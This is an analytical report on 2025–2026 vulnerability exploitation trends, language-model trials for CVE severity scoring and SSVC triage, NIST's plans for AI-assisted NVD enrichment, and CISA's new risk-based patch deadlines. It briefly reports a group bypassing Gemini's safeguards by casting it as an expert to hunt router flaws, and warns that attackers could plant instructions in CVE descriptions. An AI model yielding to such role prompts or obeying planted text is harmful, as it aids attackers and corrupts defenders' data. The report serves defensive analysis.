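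VulnCheck counted 75 flaws first attacked between one and 31 days after publication in the first half of 2026. A second set of counts in its chart, which matches its figures for 2025, shows only 80 for that whole year. The number attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 256 in 2025, an average of 128 per half-year, to 116 in the first half of 2026. The total number of early attacks held steady at about 200, but a larger share were on flaws that defenders had at least a short chance to patch.

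Google suggests that attackers may be using language models to work backwards from patches. The lines a patch changes show where the flaw was. A model can compare the old and new versions of the program, read the vendor's notice and any demonstration code, and help write a working attack. If this is right, when a defender's AI finds and fixes a flaw, the patch also helps attackers target anyone slow to install it. However, neither study measured how attackers wrote their code.

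The best-documented example is CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let anyone run commands without logging in. An AI agent made by Hacktron AI found it without human help, and BeyondTrust released a fix in early February. Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. The attackers stole data and installed cryptocurrency-mining software. The case shows that attackers can exploit an AI-found flaw within days of disclosure, but it doesn't show that AI made them faster. Google calls confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator and not yet a trend.

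Google's figures also suggest that volume is a poor measure of the danger. Antipov reports that about 5,000 CVEs published from January to August mentioned the Linux kernel, and that Google saw none of them used as a zero-day. However, Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that the number of flaws Google rates as high risk rose faster than the total, from 131 in January to 350 in August. Google reserves this rating for flaws that attackers could exploit reliably and on a wide scale. Even so, high-risk flaws were only about 3% of August's disclosures, and Google attributed part of the increase to a few vendors releasing many at once.

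### Eighty days or minus seven

Published figures for how fast attackers move seem to conflict. VulnCheck's median time from publication to the first evidence of attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report, estimates that attacks in 2025 began a mean of seven days before the patch came out. The mean was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

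| | Starting point | Flaws included | Statistic | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | CVE becomes public | Any age, newly known to be exploited | Median | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Kutscher, for Mandiant | Vendor releases a patch | Mostly zero-days | Mean | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |

The mean time from patch to exploitation depends most on the mix of flaws counted. Google tracked 90 zero-days among the 127 exploited flaws disclosed in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). By definition, attackers used every zero-day before its patch, so about 70% of the delays in a mean over these flaws are negative. VulnCheck's list includes many flaws that had been public for months or years before anyone noticed an attack.

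An invented example shows how the same attackers can produce both numbers. Suppose they use ten flaws, seven of them 19 days before the patch and three of them 21 days after it. The mean time from patch to use is minus seven days. Suppose they also use ten older flaws, the first 139 days after its patch and the rest after longer delays. If each CVE becomes public on the day of its patch, the median for all twenty is halfway between 21 and 139, or 80 days.

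A few very old flaws can pull the mean far above the median of the same data. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that the median time for a flaw to reach CISA KEV fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5.

The lower numbers don't always mean attackers have sped up. VulnCheck's median fell mainly because old flaws made up less of the list. By the chart's counts, flaws more than a year old fell from 36% of the total in 2025 to 30% in early 2026, while those attacked within 31 days stayed at 38% to 39%. When CNAs publish many more CVEs, a larger share of the flaws available to attackers are new, so the median can drop even if each attacker works at the same speed.

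Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* has a different problem. It reports that the average time from disclosure to the first observed attack fell from 745 days for 2020 to 44 days for 2025. If Flashpoint grouped flaws by year of disclosure, much of that fall is because recent flaws have had less time to be attacked. A flaw disclosed in 2025 cannot have a delay of 745 days until 2027, so the recent averages would rise as attackers exploit more flaws from those years.

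Some of Mandiant's dates are also estimates, even among the 138 flaws for which it had reliable observations in 2023. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, an account of that year's figures, reports that many organisations never disclose when an attack started, or give only the month or quarter. Attackers used 12% of the n-days within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month.

Such a breakdown is more useful than any average for deciding how fast to patch. In VulnCheck's list for the first half of 2026, attacks on 23% of the flaws began by the day of publication, and no patching schedule could have prevented them. Attacks on another 15% began within the next 31 days and on the other 61% later, so a company that installed every patch within a month would have been ahead of the first known attack in about three out of five cases. New US rules that call for some patches within three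 days target the 15% first attacked within those 31 days.

Patching is also still useful despite the minus-seven-day figure, because more attackers usually follow the first. Help Net Security describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups used before a patch existed. Three more groups started using it after Microsoft released the patch, and they could succeed only against organisations that had not yet installed it.

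### Attacks missing from CISA's list

VulnCheck runs decoy hosts with real copies of vulnerable software. During the first half of 2026, these hosts recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws. CISA had added only 12 of the 61 to its KEV catalog, so an organisation that treated the catalog as a complete list of exploited flaws would have missed 49 that attackers were using against ordinary internet-connected machines.

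Two of the flaws missing from CISA KEV when VulnCheck wrote its report are in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Attackers used them to break in, steal passwords and keys, install cryptocurrency miners and try to reach other machines, which is much more serious than scanning the internet to see who runs Langflow.

CISA probably leaves out some flaws on purpose, because federal agencies must act on every flaw it lists. A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in content management systems, the programs that run websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins that few agencies are likely to use. CISA may also take longer to confirm some flaws. It was the first to report an attack on 19 of the 495, the sixth-highest count of any organisation.

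The gap probably made EPSS look less efficient in Martinuz and Ceravolo's test, because the test relied on CISA's listings and so would have counted some exploited vulnerabilities as false alarms.

VulnCheck sells data on exploited vulnerabilities, so it has a reason to stress what CISA's free list leaves out. Anyone can compare that list with VulnCheck's basic catalog, which is also free, but outsiders cannot check what the decoys recorded. Flashpoint also found CISA's list incomplete. Its own list of exploited flaws, like VulnCheck's, was several times longer.

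### Attacks found late or not at all

All of these counts are minimums, and the newest are the least complete. Only 191 of the 495 flaws had their first known attack within 31 days of publication. If evidence about this year's CVEs arrives at a similar pace, attackers will eventually use at least two and a half times as many of them as they used in the first month. VulnCheck is more cautious and says it is too early to tell whether attacks will catch up with publication.

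Strong bug-finding models also arrived late in the period, in April and May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Few of Glasswing's findings had become public CVEs by the end of June, so VulnCheck's 1.3% mainly reflects earlier, weaker tools.

The organisations that report attacks detect some kinds of attack much better than others. The WordPress specialists Patchstack and Wordfence were the first to report 90 of the 495 flaws. CrowdSec and the Shadowserver Foundation, whose sensors watch traffic across the internet, reported another 121. Such organisations are good at catching criminals who attack thousands of sites at once, but are much less likely to notice a spy agency that uses a flaw against a few ministries.

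Spies' attacks often stay hidden for a long time. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in 2025 in edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, and think the true number was higher because most of these devices can't run software that detects intrusions. Kutscher reports that intruders using one kind of malware stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90, so the record of how the break-in began is gone by the time someone discovers it.

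Changes in who is tracking flaws can also raise the count of exploited CVEs without any new attacks. Giving a CVE number to a flaw that attackers already use helps defenders, but it adds to the count. VulnCheck links a jump in exploited CVEs from 2024 onwards to WordPress security companies assigning many more CVE numbers to plugin flaws. VulnCheck itself published the CVEs for 34 of the 495.

These gaps affect the measured level of exploitation more than the trend, as long as they stay about the same size from year to year. The measured trend would be wrong if attackers were moving to methods that sensors miss. Google's analysts think this may have happened with web browsers, where the number of detected zero-days has fallen to historic lows. Better protection explains some of the fall, but attackers have also become better at hiding.

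### Attacks built with AI

Direct evidence that attackers use AI to exploit vulnerabilities is recent and consists of individual cases. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. In May 2026, Google identified the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that a criminal group built the exploit for a mass attack, which Google stopped before it began.

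Another group, APT45 from North Korea, has used AI on flaws that were already public. It sent thousands of repetitive prompts to a model to analyse the flaws and check whether attack code worked, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google thought managing such a large collection of attacks would have been impractical without AI. The same report describes a suspected Chinese group that got around the safeguards of Gemini, Google's model, by telling it to act as an expert and look for flaws in TP-Link routers.

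APT45's work is the most relevant to triage. Attackers ignore most CVEs partly because turning a flaw into a reliable attack takes skilled work, and a model that does this easily would make many neglected flaws worth using. The share of CVEs that attackers use could then rise, and forecasts trained on past attacks would be slow to reflect the change. So far, VulnCheck's flat count of early attacks doesn't show this happening on a large scale, though the growth in n-days is what one would expect to see first.

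By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was reporting that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work on their own. Google's count of exploited flaws stops in August, so it doesn't cover the next three months, when CNAs published 49,146 CVEs, nearly half of the year's total through November.

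## Trials and proposals for automating enrichment and triage

By November CNAs were publishing about five times as many CVEs a month as NIST had been analysing in the spring. People can't close that gap, but language models might, since enrichment mostly means reading public documents and filling in fields. How well they could do it depends on the field. Researchers have mostly tested models on severity scores, which CNAs usually supply anyway, and hardly at all on product names, which take up most of the analysts' time and which many scanners need to work.

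### Severity scores from a short description

Researchers usually test a model by having it read a CVE's description and choose values for the eight Base metrics of CVSS 3.1, then comparing its choices with the published ones. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) tested six models this way on more than 31,000 CVEs, withholding the CVE numbers so that the models could not use them to recall published scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best overall. The table compares it with a rule that gives every flaw the most common answer.

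| Metric | Commonest answer every time | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 72.7% | 88.0% |
| Attack Complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% |
| Privileges Required | 49.5% | 71.6% |
| User Interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% |

GPT-5's ratings for Attack Complexity were hardly better than rating every flaw "Low". For Privileges Required, the models often confused flaws that require an ordinary account to exploit with flaws that require none.

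A much smaller model can do about as well if it is trained on past scores. Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, trained Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on CVEs from 2022 and 2023, which took two and a half hours on a single Apple chip. On 36,325 CVEs from 2024, the model got all eight CVSS metrics right 48.8% of the time and the severity band right 69.9% of the time. A much older technique, which only weighs the words in the description, got 44.1% and 67.1%.

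Before training, the same model named the right severity band for only 20.8% of a sample of 2,000 CVEs, and its score matched its own vector only 3.4% of the time. When the researchers instead calculated the scores from its vectors, the share of CVEs with the right band rose to 43.5%. A model should therefore choose the metrics and leave the arithmetic to ordinary code.

Both studies suggest that the descriptions limit accuracy as much as the models do. The trained model predicted the wrong band for 30% of the CVEs and the word-weighing method for 33%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 10% of the CVEs, but both were wrong on 24%. Jafarikhah and colleagues likewise found that their models failed on many of the same CVEs and that combining their answers barely helped. They blame descriptions that are ambiguous or leave out important context.

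The published scores are also an imperfect standard for judging models. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General had three of its cybersecurity specialists score 69 flaws, with two scoring each flaw. The two specialists produced the same vector for only eight flaws (12%). The office found similar inconsistency when it tried an AI model. The trained model agreed with the published vector four times as often as these specialists agreed with each other. However, the specialists had less practice than NIST's analysts, who train for several months and check each other's work.

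Some of the trained model's errors may only reflect a change in who scored the CVEs. Dixit and colleagues treat the published scores as NIST's, but NIST enriched only about 18,300 CVEs in 2024, and most of the others from that year were still waiting at the end of 2025. CNAs or CISA therefore probably supplied about half of the scores used to test the model, and organisations differ in how they score.

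### Four models on SSVC decisions

SSVC turns judgements about a flaw into one of four instructions (Track, Track\*, Attend or Act). *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could make those judgements. It used a random sample of 384 CVEs for which CISA's Vulnrichment programme had published answers to the first three SSVC questions, and treated CISA's answers as correct.

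The fourth question, about the organisation's mission and the public's well-being, has no public answer, so the researchers invented three organisations: a country's only power company (high importance), a supermarket chain (medium) and a small town's leisure centre (low).

The researchers used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, leaving out the makers' most expensive models to save money. They tried twelve prompt designs. Some gave only an instruction, while others added worked examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning, told the model to criticise and revise its answer, or gave it a role. They ran each combination three times, making 384 × 4 × 12 × 3 × 3 = 165,888 queries. The models answered the four questions, and ordinary code applied the decision tree.

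The next table gives each model's F1 score with its best prompt. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's answers of a given kind that are right) with recall (the share of the true cases it finds), and a perfect score is 1.

| SSVC question | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Automatable | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
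| Technical impact | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Mission and well-being | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

GPT-4o mini's score on exploitation ranged from 0.13 to 0.63 depending on the wording of the prompt, and the four techniques with the highest peak scores all included worked examples. The table shows the best of twelve prompts, picked after the results were known, so a team that had to choose a prompt in advance would probably do worse.

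The models did worst on mission and well-being, but an organisation doesn't need a model for that question because it knows which of its systems matter and can record this once. They did best on exploitation, which can partly be answered by looking the flaw up in lists such as CISA KEV. The two questions that require technical judgement are whether an attacker can automate the attack and how much control it gives them, and no model scored above 0.66 on either.

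The final labels were considerably worse than the separate answers:

| | Right label | Too urgent | Not urgent enough | No usable answer | Marked Attend or Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54% | 19% | 12% | 16% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 43% | 5% | 24% | 46% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21% | 29% | 2% | 47% | 28% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19% | 64% | 2% | 15% | 66% |
| CISA's answers | | | | | 8% |

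A program that always answered "Track" would have been right in 79% of cases, more than any of the models, but it would never have flagged an urgent flaw. All four models overstated the danger more often than they understated it. Claude 3 Haiku chose Act for about 62% of flaws whether it was advising the power company or the leisure centre. With CISA's answers, none of the leisure centre's flaws called for Act.

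### Why too much urgency is costly

If a team can handle only a fixed number of flaws, rating one too high may keep the team from handling a dangerous one. For a team with time to spare, the same mistake only creates some unnecessary work.

Suppose 1,000 flaws arrive, 76 of them deserve urgent treatment (the share in CISA's answers), and the team can treat 100 urgently. With correct labels it treats all 76. Now suppose a model marks all 76 as urgent but also marks others. The team can't tell them apart, so it treats 100 of the marked flaws at random:

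urgent flaws treated = 76 × 100 ÷ number marked

At its rate of 16.4%, Gemini would mark 164 flaws, and the team would treat about 46 of the 76 urgent ones. At its rate of 66%, Claude 3 Haiku would mark 660, and the team would treat about 12 of the urgent ones. Both models would mark every urgent flaw, but the team would leave about 30 untreated with Gemini and about 64 with Claude 3 Haiku.

Dixit and colleagues' model, trained to predict severity scores, rated 7,568 CVEs Critical when only 4,800 were. It caught 77% of the truly Critical CVEs, but more than half of its Critical ratings were wrong. A team with time for 4,800 CVEs, picked at random from the model's list, would reach about 2,340 of the truly Critical ones. The model gave 20% of all CVEs a score of 9.8, twice the actual share. When a description left out the conditions that make a flaw harder to exploit, the model tended to give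 the flaw the usual score for its type.

Inflated severity ratings make triage harder when they put mild and serious flaws in the same top band. Raising every rating equally would do no harm, because the order would stay the same. A model that ranks flaws against each other might therefore be more useful than one that labels them separately, but neither study tested that.

### What newer models might change

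All of these models are older than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the SSVC study used models from 2024 and January 2025. Even papers from October 2026 used old models. Phi-3.5-mini came out in 2024, and *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of how models misjudge severity in bug-bounty reports, tested nothing newer than DeepSeek R1. No one seems to have published a test of a 2026 model on CVSS metrics or SSVC decisions.

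The closest evidence is Anthropic's disclosure ledger, in which Claude rated findings High or Critical much more often than the maintainers did. Anthropic's newer models therefore still seem to overrate severity, at least for bugs they found themselves.

Newer models should nonetheless do better than these tests suggest, particularly if they can gather their own evidence. Most of the CVSS tests gave the model only a paragraph, while NIST's analysts also read the linked advisories and search the web. A current AI agent can do the same, and for open-source software it can also read the corrected code. For a closed-source product with a one-line advisory, though, a better model has no more evidence to work from.

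### Product names and duplicates

Automation would save the most work in identifying affected products, and mistakes there are also the hardest to see. A person may notice that a wrong severity score looks odd, but a wrong CPE name or version range makes scanners raise false alarms or silently miss vulnerable machines.

For example, the prose of the n8n flaw's OSV entry leaves out two of the fixed versions, so a model that relied on the prose would mark patched servers as vulnerable. The opposite mistake, ending the range of affected versions too early, would hide vulnerable servers.

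OpenCVE, which mirrors the public databases, already offers an AI feature that adds missing data to CVE records. But no published trial seems to measure how often an AI system gets CPE names or version ranges right. Such a trial would be easy to set up, because NIST's past entries provide tens of thousands of answers to check against. It should count missed products separately from wrongly added ones, since a missed product is usually the worse error.

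Ordinary software can catch some mistakes. *FORGE*, the automated attack-testing system, looks up each vulnerable package version in the public registry before using it, because vulnerability databases sometimes list versions that never existed. A similar check could reject a CPE name that isn't in NIST's dictionary. Neither check shows whether a real version of a real product has the flaw, and commercial software often has no public registry.

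No published trial has tested automated removal of duplicates either. Merging CVEs on wording alone could drop a real flaw from the queue, because Microsoft reuses the same sentences for different flaws, and Dixit and colleagues found near-identical descriptions for flaws in different packages. Comparing the faulty code or the fixes would be more reliable, but it requires access to the code.

### Confirming that a flaw is real

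Systems such as *FORGE* add evidence that severity scores and EPSS lack, by trying to trigger each flaw in a sealed environment.

*FORGE* uses one AI agent to gather public information about a flaw and another to build a small application around the real vulnerable package. A third agent then tries to trigger the flaw. A separate model judges the result from what the application actually did, so the verdict doesn't rely on the attacking agent's own account. The outcome is one of four levels, from no evidence to full compromise.

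*FORGE* tried to trigger 603 CVEs using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, both from 2025, and succeeded on 409 (67.8%), at an average cost of $1.50 per CVE. At that price, one attempt at every CVE published in November would cost about $26,000, which is small next to the roughly $7.5 million that the NVD cost in 2023. But the test excluded memory errors in C and C++ programs, the kind of flaw that many of the forged SQLite advisories described.

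A failed attempt is weak evidence that the flaw doesn't exist, because most failures happened before the system could test for it. The system could not build and run a suitable application for 179 of the 603 CVEs, and it triggered all but 15 of the remaining 424.

Triggering a flaw successfully isn't much help in ranking it either. *FORGE* triggered close to 68% of flaws whether their CVSS or EPSS scores were high or low. The paper concludes that those scores don't measure whether a flaw can be triggered. The steady rate also means that a successful trigger barely separates the flaws that EPSS rates as likely to be exploited from the rest. Patching everything *FORGE* could trigger would mean patching about two-thirds of the list and, if EPSS is roughly right, would cover about two-thirds of the attacks, which is no better than patching the same number of flaws at random.

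The system also built the application so that the flaw would be reachable, whereas a company's own copy may sit behind a login page or never use the faulty function. Confirmation is therefore most useful at the start, for throwing out invented or mistaken reports, and less useful for deciding which real flaws to patch first.

### NIST's tool and its questions

In April, NIST told the inspector general that it was exploring automated severity scoring. In August, Harold Booth and Jon Boyens wrote in NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* that NIST had begun work on V-etalon, a tool that uses AI to help enrich vulnerability records. They hoped it would eventually provide a foundation for evaluating vulnerability information, and said NIST would release it on GitHub.

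NIST then scheduled a webinar for 17 September on an AI agent workflow for enrichment, presumably the same project. The programme in NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* covered the system's architecture, the problems that came up in building it, and early results from using it at the NVD, which means NIST had started trying the tool on real work by then. NIST's written announcements don't describe the architecture or give any results, so readers can't judge from them how much of the queue the tool could take over.

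On 12 August NIST also published a request for information, seeking public comment on modernising the NVD. In it, NIST criticised the "inadequacies" of relying on "periodic scanning, static prioritization, and manual remediation", as quoted by The Stack. NIST wants vulnerability management to be continuous, automated and tailored to each organisation's circumstances.

The questions cover seven areas, from how organisations manage vulnerabilities to what the NVD should become. Several bear directly on automation:

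- Which tasks can AI do, and which should people review? (TechInformed reports that NIST also asked about auditing AI-assisted priorities and about safeguards for AI-written fixes.)
- Are today's identifiers, product naming schemes and severity scores good enough? ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) picks out this question for people who work on standards.
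- How can the NVD connect better with vendors' advisories, vulnerability disclosure programmes and companies' inventories of their own systems?

Comments closed on 13 October. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a post by disclose.io, which promotes vulnerability disclosure programmes, recommended that responses name several risks. A model can confidently produce wrong product names and version ranges, and scanners will use them as if they were correct. Nobody checks the flaws a model fails to flag. Models trained on earlier AI-written records can repeat and compound their mistakes. Attackers can influence CVE descriptions, and might hide instructions in one to steer the model that reads it (prompt injection).

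Planted text is a realistic danger because the CVE list already accepts descriptions from strangers, as the SQLite forgeries showed. The training problem may also grow. Dixit and colleagues trained their model on scores from 2022 and 2023, when NIST still scored nearly every CVE. NIST now scores far fewer new CVEs, so future models will have fewer of its analysts' judgements to learn from.

To limit these risks, disclose.io asks NIST to publish error rates, label which fields a person has reviewed, set a deadline for handling corrections, and keep people in charge of anything that affects compliance. It also wants NIST to report how long enrichment takes for obscure products, since the policy nearly guarantees good coverage of CISA KEV. These conditions are sensible, and published error rates matter most because without them users can't decide which fields to trust.

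*The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Nick Leiserson, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, proposes four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem rather than the NVD alone. The Institute for Security and Technology submitted it jointly with the Software Safety Institute.

### Better records from vendors, or a better centre

The main alternative to central automation is to require whoever publishes a CVE to supply complete data. A vendor knows which versions contain the faulty code, while an analyst or a model at NIST has to infer this from an advisory. Vendors can also base a severity score on information they haven't made public. The data would be ready on the day of publication, and better descriptions would address the weakness that both CVSS studies identified.

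NIST can't impose this by itself. As disclose.io points out, some of the fixes people want from NIST would require changing the CVE Program's rules, which leave severity scores and machine-readable product names optional.

NIST is developing a console that would let vendors and other outsiders add entries to its product dictionary themselves instead of emailing them. It is also rewriting the CPE specification, partly to describe hardware better, and considering other ways of naming products.

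Many publishers may be unable to meet strict requirements for their records. If large vendors struggle with the CPE format, a volunteer project already overwhelmed by bug reports is unlikely to do better. The requirements might also lead some CNAs to publish fewer records, or to fill in fields carelessly to get records accepted. A vendor's data still needs an outside check, even though the evidence that vendors bias their scores is weak.

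A central service can apply one method to everyone. NIST argued to the inspector general that its analysts' scores let people compare flaws from different vendors on nearly equal terms. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, similarly argued that insurers, researchers and government agencies use the NVD as a whole as a common reference, and that commercial suppliers can't replace it because they cover what their customers need. If organisations fill the gaps privately, they will work from different accounts of the same flaw.

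Federal law also states that NIST's director "shall assign severity metrics" to vulnerabilities in open-source software. NIST's lawyers read this as a duty to score, while the inspector general notes that the law doesn't require CVSS or a calculated score. Under the inspector general's reading, NIST could meet the duty with a simpler rating or an automated one.

The two approaches would work best on different fields. Vendors should state the affected versions, since only they know them for closed products. A central system could then check that the product and version exist, compare the score with the description and send conflicts to an analyst. It would still have to draft product data for vendors that supply none, and those drafts would most need a label and a published error rate.

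## Patch rules that sort by risk instead of severity

Better data on a flaw help only if an organisation has a rule that turns them into a patching deadline. Until June 2026, CISA set federal agencies' deadlines by CVSS score for internet-facing systems and by KEV listing for all systems. It then replaced both rules with a sixteen-line table that does not use CVSS scores.

### Tables instead of scores

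SSVC avoids the arithmetic that critics of CVSS object to. Its labels have no weights, and its designers list every combination of answers in a table and choose an action for each.

CISA's original SSVC tree has three possible answers on exploitation, two on automation, two on technical impact and three on the importance of the system. That makes 36 combinations, few enough for a committee to debate one at a time. The eight Base metrics of CVSS 3.1 have 2,592 combinations, and few people could explain why a particular one scores 7.4.

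A table puts many flaws in the same group and doesn't rank them within it. A team with 300 flaws due on Thursday and time to fix 100 needs another way to choose.

Jonathan Spring led the 2018 criticism of the CVSS formula and was the first author of the 2019 paper that introduced SSVC. He is now a senior technical adviser at CISA. He and Chris Butera, the acting head of its cybersecurity division, wrote the blog post explaining the new table, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

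### CISA's four questions

CISA issues compulsory orders to civilian agencies, called Binding Operational Directives (BODs). BOD 19-02, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix Critical flaws and 30 days to fix High ones on systems reachable from the internet. BOD 22-01, from 2021, set up the CISA KEV catalog and normally gave agencies two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, calls this a flat timeline because the deadline was the same for a public web server and a machine in a locked room.

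On 10 June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced these deadlines with ones based on four questions:

- Is the machine publicly exposed, meaning that strangers can reach it over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA KEV?
- Can attackers reliably automate the whole attack?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the software (or reveal everything on the system), or only partial control?

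The agency answers the question about exposure, and CISA publishes answers to the other three. The deadlines below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, which reproduces the directive's table. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

| Machine and flaw | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
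|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, not in CISA KEV | next upgrade | next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Exposed, not in CISA KEV | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Internal, in CISA KEV | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Exposed, in CISA KEV | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine, which could be years away.

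The deadlines depend mostly on the number of worrying answers. Three or four always mean three days, two usually mean 14 days, and one usually means 60. The exceptions give more weight to evidence of attacks. A flaw whose only worrying answer is a CISA KEV listing has a 14-day deadline, while one whose only worrying answer is total control can wait for the next upgrade.

CISA made the change mainly so that agencies would stop "treating all vulnerabilities and systems equally". It also warned that attackers' use of AI might shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. Severity scores were a poor way to save effort because about half of all CVEs score 7.0 or more, so BOD 19-02 set deadlines for about half the flaws on an exposed server. The only measure of severity in the new table is the question about control, and that answer can't set a short deadline by itself.

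CISA also left out two parts of its original SSVC tree, public attack code and the importance of the system. The only test for exploitation is now whether CISA has listed the flaw, and an exposed benefits system has the same deadline as an exposed site for canteen menus. Leaving out importance makes the rule easier to audit, because outsiders can scan for exposure but not importance. It is harder to defend leaving out attack code, which is among the strongest inputs in EPSS.

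The directive doesn't bind contractors directly. Agencies must instead review their contracts with companies that run or support their systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). CISA encourages everyone else to adopt the approach.

### One flaw on two servers

Suppose an agency runs two copies of a file-sharing program, one that the public uses to send in documents and one that staff use on the internal network. A researcher reports a flaw that lets anyone who can connect to the program take it over without an account. CISA decides that attackers can automate the attack and that it gives them total control. The flaw scores 9.8 under CVSS on both copies.

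| | Exposed server | Internal server |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules, before CISA lists the flaw | 15 days | no CISA deadline |
| Old rules, after listing | 14 days | 14 days |
| New table, before listing | 3 days | 60 days |
| New table, after listing | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |

The new table gives the two servers different deadlines when nobody has seen an attack, which is when the agency has the most freedom to choose what to do first. If CISA lists the flaw on day 20, the agency should already have patched the exposed server, but it has three days left to patch the internal one instead of 40. An agency that takes the full 60 days on many internal machines therefore risks having to patch the remaining ones in three days.

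The n8n flaw gives attackers total control, but CISA judged that they can't automate the attack. If CISA had reached that view immediately and the deadline had been counted from the day of publication, the new table would have required agencies to patch an exposed n8n server by 2 January 2026. The actual due date, under BOD 22-01, was 25 March. The 2 January deadline falls after the first reported signs of attacks but before the attempts seen in mid-January. The new table would have let agencies leave an internal n8n server until its next upgrade, but once CISA listed the flaw, they would have had 14 days to patch it.

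BOD 19-02 would also have covered the exposed server, but the deadline would have been 15 days if the agency used GitHub's score of 9.9 and 30 days if it used NIST's 8.8. Answering the new questions also takes judgement, and a different answer on automation would cut the exposed server's deadline from 14 days to three. But CISA publishes its answer, so every agency starts from the same one.

Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found CISA's answers for only 45.8% of CVEs, although the directive states that CISA publishes them for every one. Most of the CVEs without answers are probably old flaws, since Vulnrichment only began in 2024. Attackers still use old flaws, so agencies have to assess these CVEs themselves or buy the answers. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells automated answers.

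### Cloud services for the government

FedRAMP, which approves cloud services and whose rules relied on NIST's CVSS scores, had planned to make providers follow new vulnerability rules from June 2027. Six days after CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) brought the date forward to 7 December 2026, when CISA's deadlines start to bind agencies. Providers that aren't ready can keep their approval under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

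Unlike CISA, FedRAMP requires a provider to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless it has evidence that they can't. If a provider applies that assumption to CISA's table, the deadline for an unlisted flaw that gives total control of an exposed server drops from 14 days to three, and for one that gives partial control, from 60 days to 14. An unlisted flaw on an internal machine can no longer wait for the next upgrade. The assumption is sensible now that AI can help attackers write and run attacks, but it will put more flaws in the three-day group.

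The rules are also more flexible about how to respond. A provider can delay the full fix if it first reduces the danger enough that an attacker can no longer automate the attack or reach the system from the internet. For flaws in CISA KEV, it must meet CISA's deadlines unless it has valid technical reasons not to.

### How quickly organisations patch

The new deadlines don't take effect until 7 December, so there is no evidence yet on whether they make agencies safer. CISA has already imposed at least one short deadline. On Tuesday 27 October, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies had two days left to fix flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. Attackers were already using the flaws, which could let them take control of a web server without a password. No count of the agencies that met the deadline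 seems to be public.

Evidence on the old rules is limited too. BOD 22-01 required agencies to report their progress on flaws in CISA KEV but didn't penalise those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA also can't force agencies to comply with its directives. In September, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reported on a review by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, which found that more than 75% of civilian agencies had missed the deadline in a different directive, on cloud security settings. Changing settings is a different task from patching, but CISA has the same enforcement problem with both.

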